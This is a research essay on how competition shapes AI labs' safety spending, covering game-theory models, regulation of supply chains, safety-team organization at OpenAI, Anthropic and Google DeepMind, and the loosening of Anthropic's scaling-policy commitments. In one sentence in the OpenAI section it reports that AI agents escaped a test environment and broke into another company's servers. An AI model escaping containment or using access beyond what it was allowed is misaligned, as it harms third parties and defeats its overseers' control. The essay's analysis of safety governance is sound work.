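Much of the pressure in Tan's model comes from the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. If the second player kept a quarter of the value, going first would be better only if the total value exceeded $250 billion, and the first player would expect a profit only if it exceeded $333 billion. The suicide region would shrink from $125 billion wide to about $83 billion. If the second player kept a third, the region would disappear. Today's labs sell competing models, and one that releases a model a month late usually keeps many of its customers. The assumption is therefore too strong for ordinary commercial competition, though it may be reasonable for AGI.

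Abraham and colleagues make a less extreme assumption, that only one of two countries develops AGI but the other still gains from adopting it. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's decision, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of acceleration, the countries are more likely to accelerate. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The size of the danger therefore affects the outcome in this model, but not in Tan's.

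Whether slowing down makes anyone safer matters more to this difference than the share that goes to the second player. The catastrophe term cancels in Tan's equations whatever that share is, so the share does not explain the difference. Tan's players are already in the race, and if one waits, the other simply deploys an equally dangerous system. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the two countries can both choose the baseline strategy and end up with a less risky AGI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise found that shared risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

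When AI companies compete, how much harm one company's safety work prevents probably depends on the kind of accident. A lab that tests its own chatbot carefully makes its own users safer, whatever its rivals do. But if it postpones a system that a rival will release next month with the same flaw, the delay prevents very little harm. Shared danger should therefore motivate a lab to improve its own product more than to delay a release.

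### Safety in the supply chain

Labs also sell access to their models to companies that build products on them. Two recent studies of this supply chain reach different conclusions about how markets and weak rules affect safety.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one lab that supplies several competing companies. The lab first decides how much safety training to give its model, then negotiates a fee with each company. The companies can add their own safety training before they compete for consumers. Accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancellation, raise a company's costs. More training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

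Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the customers invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profit. Suppose a travel agency can spend $4 million on a more reliable chatbot and earn an extra $5 million, of which $3 million comes from people who leave other agencies. The agency gains $1 million, but the agencies as a group spend $4 million to earn $2 million. Each agency still has a reason to invest, so travelers get safer chatbots.

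The lab may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its work. If safety training costs the lab $10 million and is worth $15 million to its customers, but the lab can collect only $9 million more in fees, it will not do the training. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for either the lab or its customers increases investment in safety, although a strict one lowers profits and might drive the lab out of the market.

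In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a weak rule can make the final product less safe. A lab builds a general model, and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use. If a rule applies only to the specialist, the lab can cut its own safety work and leave the specialist to make up the difference.

In their simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters. Suppose each unit of safety in the product earns $4 million, which the two companies split equally. A company's cost in millions of dollars is the square of the units it adds, so one unit costs $1 million and two cost $4 million. Without a rule, each company adds one unit and makes $3 million, and the product has two units of safety. Now suppose a law requires the specialist to deliver at least 1.6 units. If the lab adds nothing, the specialist will add all 1.6 itself,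 because it still makes a small profit. The lab then earns $3.2 million without spending anything on safety, and the product is less safe than before the law.

Regulating both companies can avoid this. If the law requires 1.5 units from the lab and three in the final product, each company makes $3.75 million, more than it would without regulation. Each wanted the other to do more, and the law assures both that the other will.

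Tsoy says the disagreement arises because Laufer and colleagues use a simpler cost function and do not directly model competition among the specialists or the same kind of bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In their model, the companies agree how to split the revenue before the lab does its safety work, so the lab keeps its share even if it then does less. In Tsoy's model, the lab does the work before it negotiates its fees, so customers can offer less for an AI model that will cost them more to make safe.

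Most of the frontier AI laws passed so far apply to developers of general models, which makes the problem described by Laufer and colleagues less likely. Many labs also sell chatbots directly to the public and suffer the consequences of their own accidents. Their incentives in that business are closer to those of Tsoy's competing travel agencies. But Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, so it is no reason to think that competition would also increase spending on controlling future models.

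### What companies in other industries kept and cut

Evidence from other industries suggests that competition can increase some kinds of voluntary spending. Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, studied American manufacturers after 34 large import tariff cuts exposed them to more foreign competition. The average tariff fell from 2.6% to 1.3%. Flammer compared 254 affected companies with 254 similar ones in industries without such a cut, using ratings that count a company's strengths in areas such as employee relations, product quality and the environment.

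Before the tariff cuts, the companies averaged 1.75 strengths. Over the next three years, the affected companies gained 0.3 to 0.4 more than the others, an increase of 18% to 23%. The difference became substantial only after two years. The two groups had followed almost the same path for the five years before the cuts, so the cuts explain the difference more convincingly than an existing trend does.

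Employee-related strengths rose by 0.17, customer-related strengths by 0.13 and environmental strengths by 0.06, while activities for society at large did not measurably change. The overall effect was more than twice as large in businesses that sold to consumers. Flammer's explanation is that American companies could not easily beat foreign rivals on price, so they tried to stand out through better relationships with the people they depended on.

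*Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) describes a broader study of about 1,800 companies in 47 countries from 2002 to 2015. In that study, stricter competition laws went together with more corporate responsibility. This supports Flammer's result, although countries that tighten their competition laws may differ in other ways.

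The comparison suggests that labs under competitive pressure will protect work that customers and employees value. It cannot show that they will spend more overall, because Flammer's ratings count a company's strengths rather than its spending. Safety work can also cause delays that employee benefits don't: a manufacturer can improve benefits without shipping its products later, but an AI lab that tests a model for another month has to postpone its release.

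*Managing Responsibly in Tough Economic Times* (Bansal, Jiang and Jung, 2015) used data on 1,666 American companies from 2003 to 2009 to examine what happened to corporate social responsibility (CSR) programs when resources suddenly ran short in the 2008–2009 recession. It distinguished tactical programs, such as one-time donations, from strategic ones that change how a company operates, for example by reworking its supply chain. According to strategy+business' *The Subtleties of CSR in Hard Times*, large companies cut back on average, but those with relatively strong finances tended to maintain their strategic programs, and some expanded them. Strategic programs are harder to reverse and more likely to give a company an advantage over its rivals.

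*Sustainability in Constrained Economic Times* (2020), which introduces a set of studies of the recession, also found that companies trimmed their sustainability work in ways that helped them compete. What they trimmed depended on their earlier choices. A company that had built its operations around a program had more to lose by ending it.

Recessions are only a partial guide to the AI industry because they reduce companies' income, while the leading labs' revenue has been growing quickly. These labs have instead been short of computing power and time before the next release. A rich lab may therefore keep paying its safety researchers but give them fewer chips. Their work would suffer even though the lab had not cut staff, and outsiders would notice only if the researchers complained, resigned or published less.

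### Which work should survive

If rivalry intensifies and the threat of regulation stays the same, these arguments predict different outcomes for different kinds of safety work.

| Safety work | How competition affects it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in current products | Customers may leave after a failure, but also if filters block harmless requests | The lab keeps them and tries to reduce unnecessary refusals |
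| Security of model weights | A theft could give rivals the lab's main asset | The lab keeps or expands it |
| Published frameworks and reports | They cost little to write, and some laws require them | The lab keeps the documents but resists promises that could delay a release |
| Dangerous-capability tests | They take time before a launch, though regulators and large customers may ask for them | The lab keeps the team but shortens or automates the tests |
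| Research on controlling future models | It needs computing power, helps rivals and has no customers yet | The lab cuts it first, starting with the largest experiments |

The last row has exceptions. Theoretical research needs few chips, so continuing it costs little more when computing power becomes scarce. A method for understanding or correcting models may also improve the lab's products, which would give managers a reason to protect it apart from regulation. Some researchers will leave for a rival if a lab stops their work, which gives the lab another reason to continue it.

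Labs also have a reason to keep long-term research groups because a specialized group can take years to rebuild. A lab that managed its safety work as an option might therefore scale back the group's largest experiments while keeping its most experienced people. If it instead dissolved a small group that used little computing power and would be hard to replace, a rise in the cost of keeping it would be a poor explanation.

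## Separate safety teams or safety built into product work

How a lab organizes its long-term safety research affects how easily the lab can cut that research. Management researchers have studied a similar problem in other industries, where the established business tends to draw money and people away from uncertain new products. They have mainly compared three solutions: putting the new work in a separate unit, asking employees to divide their time between new and established work, and alternating between periods that favor each.

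### Separate units with shared leaders

In *The Ambidextrous Organization*, O'Reilly and Tushman (2004) compared four ways of organizing work on breakthrough innovations, using 35 attempts by 15 business units in nine industries.

| Design | Attempts | Share that reached their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the regular departments | 7 | 25% |
| Cross-functional team, outside the usual management hierarchy | 9 | None |
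| Independent unit without support from senior management | 4 | None |
| Separate unit whose leaders are part of the company's senior management | 15 | More than 90% |

The established business almost always held steady or improved when a company used a separate unit with shared leaders, but it often declined under the other designs. Regular departments did just as well when the innovation was meant to replace an existing product directly.

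Eight attempts switched to the separate design partway through, and seven of them improved substantially. Three switched away from it, and two of those got substantially worse. These switches are stronger evidence than the overall success rates because they allow a comparison of the same attempt under both designs. Still, a company that changes an attempt's structure may change its leader and budget at the same time.

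The study has other weaknesses. The companies chose their own designs, so the better-managed ones may have preferred separate units and succeeded for other reasons. O'Reilly and Tushman, who had promoted this kind of organization since 1996, also counted useful learning as a success, which is a matter of judgment. The 25% rate does not fit seven attempts, since one success would be 14% and two would be 29%.

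Their account of USA Today shows how a separate unit can fail. In 1995 the paper set up an online news service with its own staff on a different floor. The head of the service belonged to the publisher's executive team, but the other executives saw the service as a competitor and had little reason to help it. The newspaper took most of the capital, and the online service ran short of cash and began to lose talented people.

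The publisher, Tom Curley, kept the online unit separate but replaced its head in 2000. He also dismissed several executives who did not support the new strategy, and tied the remaining executives' bonuses to growth across print, online and television. Before the bonus change, a seat on the executive team had not protected the unit while the other executives gained nothing from its success.

### Employees who divide their own time

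Gibson and Birkinshaw (2002), in *Contextual Determinants of Organizational Ambidexterity*, studied companies that let individual employees decide how to balance competing demands. For example, a salesperson might choose each day between pursuing this quarter's target and spending time with a new customer who needs something different. They surveyed 4,234 people in 41 business units of ten multinational companies.

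The survey measured how well each unit's activities worked toward the same goals, called alignment in the study (unrelated to AI alignment), and how quickly the unit could adapt. The five units that scored high on both averaged 4.60 out of 7 for performance, and the 18 with middling scores on both averaged 4.10. Units that were better at adapting than at alignment averaged 3.74, and those that were better at alignment averaged 3.21.

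Managers rated their own unit's performance, and in the main analysis the same managers also rated its alignment and adaptability. Managers who are pleased with their unit may rate it highly on everything. When Gibson and Birkinshaw used alignment and adaptability ratings from more junior staff instead, the top two groups were almost equal, at 4.13 and 4.11. The survey covered a single period, so it cannot show whether balance made the units successful or success made balance easier.

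Gibson and Birkinshaw argue that employees balance the two kinds of work well when managers combine ambitious goals and accountability with support and trust. Employees burn out if they get only the pressure, and a unit that offers only support becomes a "country club" where little gets done. One of the five best units, a software company's consulting business, had a lot of pressure and high turnover, and an employee compared it to a Ferrari engine that could burn out at any minute.

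Both designs have drawbacks. Separate units duplicate effort, lose touch with each other and can lower morale in the established business. When the same people do both kinds of work, their roles become unclear and the established work usually crowds out the rest. Gibson and Birkinshaw still expected the integrated design to last longer, because the whole organization learns to adapt. Companies can also combine the two designs, as Hewlett-Packard, 3M and Intel have done, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Ambidexterity Into an Organization*.

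### Alternating between the two

A company can also concentrate on new ideas for a few years and then on efficiency. Nickerson and Zenger proposed in 2002 that this can work because habits change more slowly than organization charts. For some time after a company reorganizes around efficiency, its employees keep the contacts and attitudes they developed while working on new ideas.

*Sailing into the wind* (Boumgarden, Nickerson and Zenger, 2012) compared well-known cases and concluded that alternating between two goals may bring higher long-run performance than pursuing both at once. *An empirical examination of vacillation theory* (2017) tested the idea on a larger scale with patent data. Companies did worse if they switched too often or too rarely, and if the changes were too small or too large.

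Alternating between commercial and safety phases seems poorly suited to AI safety. A lab that neglected safety during a commercial phase could release a harmful model before the next safety phase began. It would also have to pay to rebuild its safety team each time.

### How much the design matters

Across many studies, the link between ambidexterity and company performance is weaker than these examples suggest. Junni, Sarala and colleagues (2013), in *Organizational ambidexterity and performance*, combined earlier results and found that the link depended heavily on the industry and on how researchers measured it. It was stronger in studies that relied on people's perceptions of performance, as Gibson and Birkinshaw's did. *Learning organizational ambidexterity* (2019) puts the corrected overall correlation from that analysis at 0.06, which would account for less than half a percent of the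 variation in performance.

*Structural and Contextual Approaches to Ambidexterity* (Fourne, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2019) examines a narrower question that is more relevant to labs, namely which design helps a company balance the two kinds of work. It combines 114 studies covering 33,492 organizations. Separate units helped companies of all sizes, especially in high-technology industries, but service companies benefited from not separating the work. An AI lab is a high-technology company that sells a service, so these results do not clearly favor either design.

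### How a safety team differs from a new business

Unlike a new business unit, which wants to sell a product, a safety team may want to stop or delay a product's release. USA Today's online service competed with the newspaper for money but had no power to stop its publication. A safety team with authority over releases is more like a bank's risk department, which must be able to refuse a trade.

Part of O'Reilly and Tushman's advice would therefore backfire. Curley got executives to cooperate by tying all their bonuses to growth, but a head of safety with the same bonus would lose money by delaying a release.

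Suppose a one-month delay costs a lab $50 million in sales and cuts the chance of a $2 billion accident from 5% to 1%. The delay reduces expected accident losses by $80 million, which is more than the lost sales, so the lab should accept it. But an executive who sees a 50% chance of having changed jobs before such an accident happens may count only $40 million of that benefit and release the model on time.

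A new business can eventually pay for itself, but a successful safety team prevents accidents, and prevented accidents are hard to cite in a budget meeting.

The comparison with a new business works better for research on controlling future models, which also needs money, computing power and senior managers who will protect it until it produces results. Dangerous-capability tests also need independence, because testers may have to give managers unwelcome news. A lab may therefore need to organize the research and the tests differently.

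Hahn, Pinkse and colleagues (2016), in *Ambidexterity for corporate social performance*, apply ambidexterity to a problem closer to AI safety. Companies start some social initiatives because they expect to profit from them and others because they think it is right. In this conceptual article, which offers no data, Hahn and colleagues argue that a company achieves more by pursuing both, because each kind can address problems the other neglects and the two can reinforce each other.

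A lab, for instance, might fund a filter because customers want it and fund research with no commercial use out of moral commitment. These motives could also reinforce each other if the lab bought a basic monitoring system to comply with the law and its researchers then improved it beyond what the law required. The hedge hypothesis covers only the business case. If Hahn and colleagues are right, a lab that funded safety purely as a hedge would leave some dangers unaddressed because no likely rule or lawsuit would make them expensive for the lab.

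*The micro-foundations of ambidexterity for corporate social performance* (Annosi, Mattarelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hahn's group recommends placing the two kinds of initiative in separate departments with formal coordination, so that the company does not marginalize the moral ones. Annosi and colleagues conducted 41 interviews with sustainability managers at eight large food-industry organizations in the Netherlands and with the people those managers worked with. They found that centralized decision-making often created tension between sustainability and profit. The managers responded by building support inside the company and connecting it with outside groups. Earlier research describes such managers as having limited power, so their success depends partly on whether senior managers listen.

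### What each design predicts

A separate safety team is protected from daily product demands, so its staff do not have to choose between running an experiment and fixing a bug that is delaying a launch. But its budget is easy to see, and an executive can close the team with a single decision. A lab can also hold back the team's work without closing it, by giving the computing power it needs to others.

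When safety work is built into product groups, a lab can't end it by closing a single team, and the people doing it know the products well. But product work can more easily displace it. Suppose a lab moves 40 safety researchers into product groups and expects them to spend half their time on safety, the equivalent of 20 full-time researchers. If pressure before launches cuts that to a quarter of their time, the lab has the equivalent of only 10, although all 40 still work there. Outsiders would probably not notice the change, and the lab's executives might not either.

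A separate team also makes a safety capability easier to manage as a real option, because the lab can compare the cost of keeping the team with the benefit it expects if regulation arrives. When hundreds of engineers each spend a few hours a week on safety, nobody knows exactly how much the lab spends on it or would save by stopping. A lab that regards safety work as a hedge should therefore prefer a separate team for the work it may want to expand or drop.

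If this reasoning is right, separate safety teams would likely close visibly, often after disputes over resources or the departure of a powerful leader. Safety work built into product teams would rarely be shut down, but its staff would likely complain that launches leave them too little time.

### OpenAI's separate teams

OpenAI is the best available test case because it has created and closed several separate safety teams. In July 2023 it formed the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years.

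Even if OpenAI had kept this pledge, the team's share of its computing power would have shrunk as the company grew. If the total tripled, the promised amount would be less than 7% of it.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which had existed for about ten months. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported that the team never received the share of computing power it was promised and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research.

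Like USA Today's online service, the team was led by a company executive and ran short of resources. But Sutskever had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. The team may have lost influence because of that conflict rather than because it was separate from product work.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for AGI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, partly to publish more freely, and OpenAI moved the other members elsewhere. A Mission Alignment team, formed in September 2024, explained the company's mission to employees and the public. OpenAI closed it in February 2026, reassigned its six or seven members and called the change a routine reorganization.

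Neither AGI Readiness nor Mission Alignment needed much computing power, so a chip shortage is a poor explanation for closing them. AGI Readiness fits the prediction that a separate team is vulnerable when its leader leaves. The closure of Mission Alignment is weaker evidence about safety, because the team worked mainly on communication and its leader, Joshua Achiam, stayed at OpenAI as chief futurist.

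OpenAI formed its Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models. The team lasted at least 33 months, more than three times as long as Superalignment. The hedge hypothesis would predict this difference, because current rules reward dangerous-capability tests more than long-term research. But testing also helps a company decide what it can release, so Preparedness might have lasted as long without any regulatory threat.

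OpenAI's record probably makes separate safety teams look more fragile than integrated ones. Journalists can report that a company has closed a named team, but are much less likely to learn that engineers across a dozen product groups have each stopped spending an afternoon a week on safety.

### The reorganization of July 2026

Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader in July 2026. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Heidecke's work had included training models to behave as intended and testing them for dangerous capabilities.

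According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader. The arrangement could give safety staff earlier access to new models and more influence over how researchers train them. It also makes one executive responsible for both advancing the models and finding reasons to hold them back. The effect on safety depends on what the company rewards that executive for.

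Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had gone further at the end of the month and disbanded Preparedness. Senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and cybersecurity. The company described the change as streamlining before a public share sale, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers.

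OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web. The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, whom OpenAI now called its head of safety. The Next Web admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

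The two accounts agree that different people lead the work on different dangers, but disagree about whether a team still connects those people. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had a full view of the dangers. This could matter because some dangers span more than one subject. A model that is only moderately good at hacking and at improving itself might be more dangerous than a specialist in either subject would conclude alone.

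That objection is much weaker if Jain has the time and staff to combine the specialists' findings. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework also assigned an internal advisory group to review test results and make recommendations to management. Such a group can put together a complete picture without running the tests itself, if the specialists have enough time to run them properly.

### The October firings and resignation

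In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said on October 9 that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the violations a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

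The researchers gave a different explanation in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Talking to METR was part of Korbak's job. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

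The public evidence does not show which account is right, and both could be partly true. The researchers may have broken company policy by sharing something they thought safety required them to share. A lab also has good reasons to protect its secrets, including the security of its model weights. Korbak and Balesni had the kind of go-between role that Annosi and colleagues describe, in which a person must satisfy both an employer and outsiders who want more information.

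The researchers said they feared that the company's statements about their dismissal had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, OpenAI may lose the benefit of dissent that March's simulation illustrates, even if it keeps every safety team. Discouraging dissent would also weaken the trust that Gibson and Birkinshaw think employees need to divide their time well, which would be a particular problem for a lab that builds safety into product work.

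David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is more direct evidence about safety work tied to product launches. Robinson led transparency work on the company's safety team and was responsible for the safety reports that accompanied 12 launches, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, Robinson argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

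According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's account, Robinson wrote that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures," which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures. TechCrunch reported no connection between the resignation and the three firings, although they came close together.

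Robinson's complaint matches the prediction for integrated work. OpenAI kept publishing the reports, so an outsider who counted them would have seen no decline, but Robinson objected that the schedule left too little time for the careful work they should reflect. This is one former employee's judgment, and the essay does not show that the time available had shrunk. A company could have had the same problem from the start and become more dangerous only because its models improved.

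### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Judging by its named teams, Anthropic seems to have a mixed design, with some groups doing research and others protecting current products. Under its October 2024 scaling policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether to release sufficiently dangerous models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, was both responsible scaling officer and chief science officer, so one senior person had responsibilities for both safety and research almost two years before OpenAI created a similar combined role.

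Given that similarity, it is hard to conclude from the organization chart alone that OpenAI's merger was a retreat. Anthropic has lost safety staff too. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February 2026 that researchers at both companies had publicly quit within about a week.

In February 2024, Google DeepMind created an AI Safety and Alignment organization that combined existing teams working on safeguards for current models with a new team for AGI safety. This is closer to O'Reilly and Tushman's design, since the long-term group is separate but shares leaders with people working on current products. Little is public about how much computing power either Google DeepMind or Anthropic reserves for this work, so comparing team names cannot show which lab protects it best.

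### Telling integration from dismantling

A company that closes a safety team usually says the work will continue elsewhere. To check this, an outsider would need to know what happened to the team's people, resources and power.

| What to check | Consistent with integration | Consistent with dismantling | What is known about OpenAI's July 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | The same people keep doing safety work for as many hours | They leave or take on product tasks | Constantin reported that nobody appeared to have lost a job |
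| Computing power | Safety experiments keep a reserved share | They have to compete with launches for chips | Not public |
| Authority to delay a release | A named person can delay one and sometimes does | Safety staff can only advise | Not public in enough detail to judge |
| Reporting line | Staff can reach someone whom the company does not reward for fast releases | They answer only to people with launch targets | The safety teams report to Glaese, who also leads research |

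Staff numbers are the easiest of these to track, but they can mislead. A second count using Olson's method could show whether OpenAI's safety staff had shrunk, but not whether they could still run the experiments they wanted.

Computing power is a better measure for research on future models because it is usually scarce. Pledging a fixed amount of it is a poor commitment in a fast-growing company, as the Superalignment pledge showed. Pledging a fixed percentage is better, as long as the company also says what counts as safety research. Otherwise it could meet the target by relabeling experiments that mainly improve its products.

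In tests for dangerous capabilities, the testers' authority matters more than their computing power. Suppose a lab's testers find a serious problem in one model out of ten. They prevent harm if they can delay that release, even though the other nine launch on schedule, but if the product team can always overrule them, their tests mainly produce documents.

An outsider could look for releases that a lab postponed after a safety finding, but an absence of delays is ambiguous. The safety team may be integrated well enough to find problems in time for engineers to fix them before the launch date, or it may have no power to delay a launch. Records of what testers recommended and what managers then did would distinguish the two cases.

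OpenAI was pausing training when Robinson left, according to The News International. Someone at the company could apparently still stop work, but it is unclear from the pause whether the safety staff could do so themselves or had to persuade an executive.

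## Exit clauses in published safety commitments

Unlike a safety team, which costs money every year, a published promise costs a lab very little until the lab has to keep it. Several labs have promised to hold back models they cannot make safe enough, but most have included an exit clause, wording that lets them relax the commitment, for instance if a rival does not match it.

### Why flexibility weakens a promise

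The freedom to walk away makes an option valuable to its holder but makes a promise less useful to other people. In *Commitment* (1991), the strategy scholar Pankaj Ghemawat described commitment as the tendency of a company's strategy to persist, and traced it to choices that are costly to reverse. A company that builds a specialized factory will probably still be using it in ten years, so its rivals can plan around it. A lab can rewrite a published policy in an afternoon, so outsiders can rely on the policy only if something else makes it hard to abandon.

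Suppose a pause would cost a lab $2 billion in sales, while breaking its promise to pause would cost $300 million because some staff and customers would leave. The lab will break the promise, and anyone who knows these figures will disregard the promise from the start. If breaking it would cost $3 billion instead, the lab will pause, and regulators, employees and rivals can rely on the promise.

The binding promise costs the lab more. There may be an even chance that a pause would prevent no harm, because a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model. An exit clause for that case would save the lab an expected $1 billion each time its safeguards fell behind. The promise still has value with such a clause if outsiders can check whether the rival has released the model. If the lab alone judges whether the clause applies, outsiders can't tell whether an exit is justified.

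A conditional promise may even influence rivals more than an unconditional one. If a lab will pause only if its rival does, the rival has a reason to pause too, whereas it could use an unconditional pause to get ahead.

### How Anthropic's exceptions grew

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out a series of AI safety levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the last. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models advanced faster than its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

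Anthropic made only one narrow exception for another developer's conduct. It could imagine loosening its rules in an "extreme emergency," such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, if AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would consult governments first. In a footnote, it said that competitors' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

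The second version reversed that reasoning. In version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the exception applied if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because its models would add little to the total danger. It would also have to acknowledge that danger, including its own models' contribution, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

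Anthropic opened the document with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but put the exception in a footnote on page 13, where a reader could easily have missed it.

Anthropic also relaxed smaller promises. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define each safety level before building models that needed the level below. That May it narrowed the range of insiders its ASL-3 security had to stop, shortly before it first applied ASL-3 to a model. It published a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good, such as that rushed tests may find less than careful ones.

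Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It removed the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic still promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological risks whatever its competitors did, but it turned its earlier promises of stronger measures, such as security that could stop a government from stealing model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry.

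| Version | Main promise | When Anthropic could do less | What it owed in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause or delay if safeguards fall behind | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Consult governments and make its case publicly where possible |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Have the required safeguards before training or deploying dangerous models | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the total risk and press for US regulation |
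| 3.0 (February 2026) | Keep ASL-3 protections and publish safety goals and risk reports | Stronger safeguards become binding only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close competitors are careful | Compare itself with competitors, report its efforts to promote regulation, and get approval from its board and an outside trust |

The most important change is to the default safeguards when nobody knows how careful the other labs are. Version 3 lets Anthropic start with weaker safeguards and requires it to raise them only if there is evidence for doing so, whereas under version 2 it started with strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them.

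### The promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out three situations in which competitors affect what Anthropic must do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate the company's own research or double the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development for as long as it thinks it has a significant lead. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but might not delay anything.

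These promises don't cover the most dangerous competitive situation, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless. Even if each of five competitors independently had a 70% chance of being careful, there would be only a 17% chance that all five were. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

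Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remained free to pause in other circumstances, and version 3.2 gave its outside trust more power over independent reviews. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. If AI tools doubled the speed of research but a chip shortage halved it, progress would continue at its old pace, so Anthropic would not count this as the doubling that makes the competitor promises apply. Anthropic now shares fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance, but has to disclose each redaction in the public version.

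### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic's official reason for version 3.0 was that one lab cannot make the industry safe. It argued that if it paused while less careful labs continued, those labs would set the pace of AI development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it mainly by describing how the old promises had affected the company. An ambitious but achievable target had worked well. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic had to stop users from tricking its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons, which required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. Karnofsky doubts that this would have happened without the policy. The next level implied protecting model weights from government-backed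 thieves, possibly within two years. He saw no way to do that without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much. A requirement like that gives employees a reason to argue that a model hasn't reached the threshold.

Karnofsky also says that a voluntary pause was never a central aim of such policies, which were meant to improve safeguards and give lawmakers something to build on. Some competitors would have seen a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He thinks admitting that companies won't stop on their own at least gives regulators accurate information.

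The critics' best argument, which applies whether or not a pause would be wise, is that Anthropic benefited from its promise while it was easy to keep, because people trusted the company or took jobs there partly because they believed it would stop if its models became too dangerous. These people expected it to adjust its tests and thresholds, but not to remove the rule connecting them to a pause. If a company can drop a promise when it becomes hard to keep, the promise never constrained it. Labs would also find it harder to agree on a joint slowdown, since each would have to take the others' word.

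Karnofsky replied that critics had offered few specific examples of who promised what and who relied on it. The exception in version 2 also weakens the critics' case, because it had already made the promise conditional. But Anthropic withdrew the promise without invoking that exception, before any rival had met its terms.

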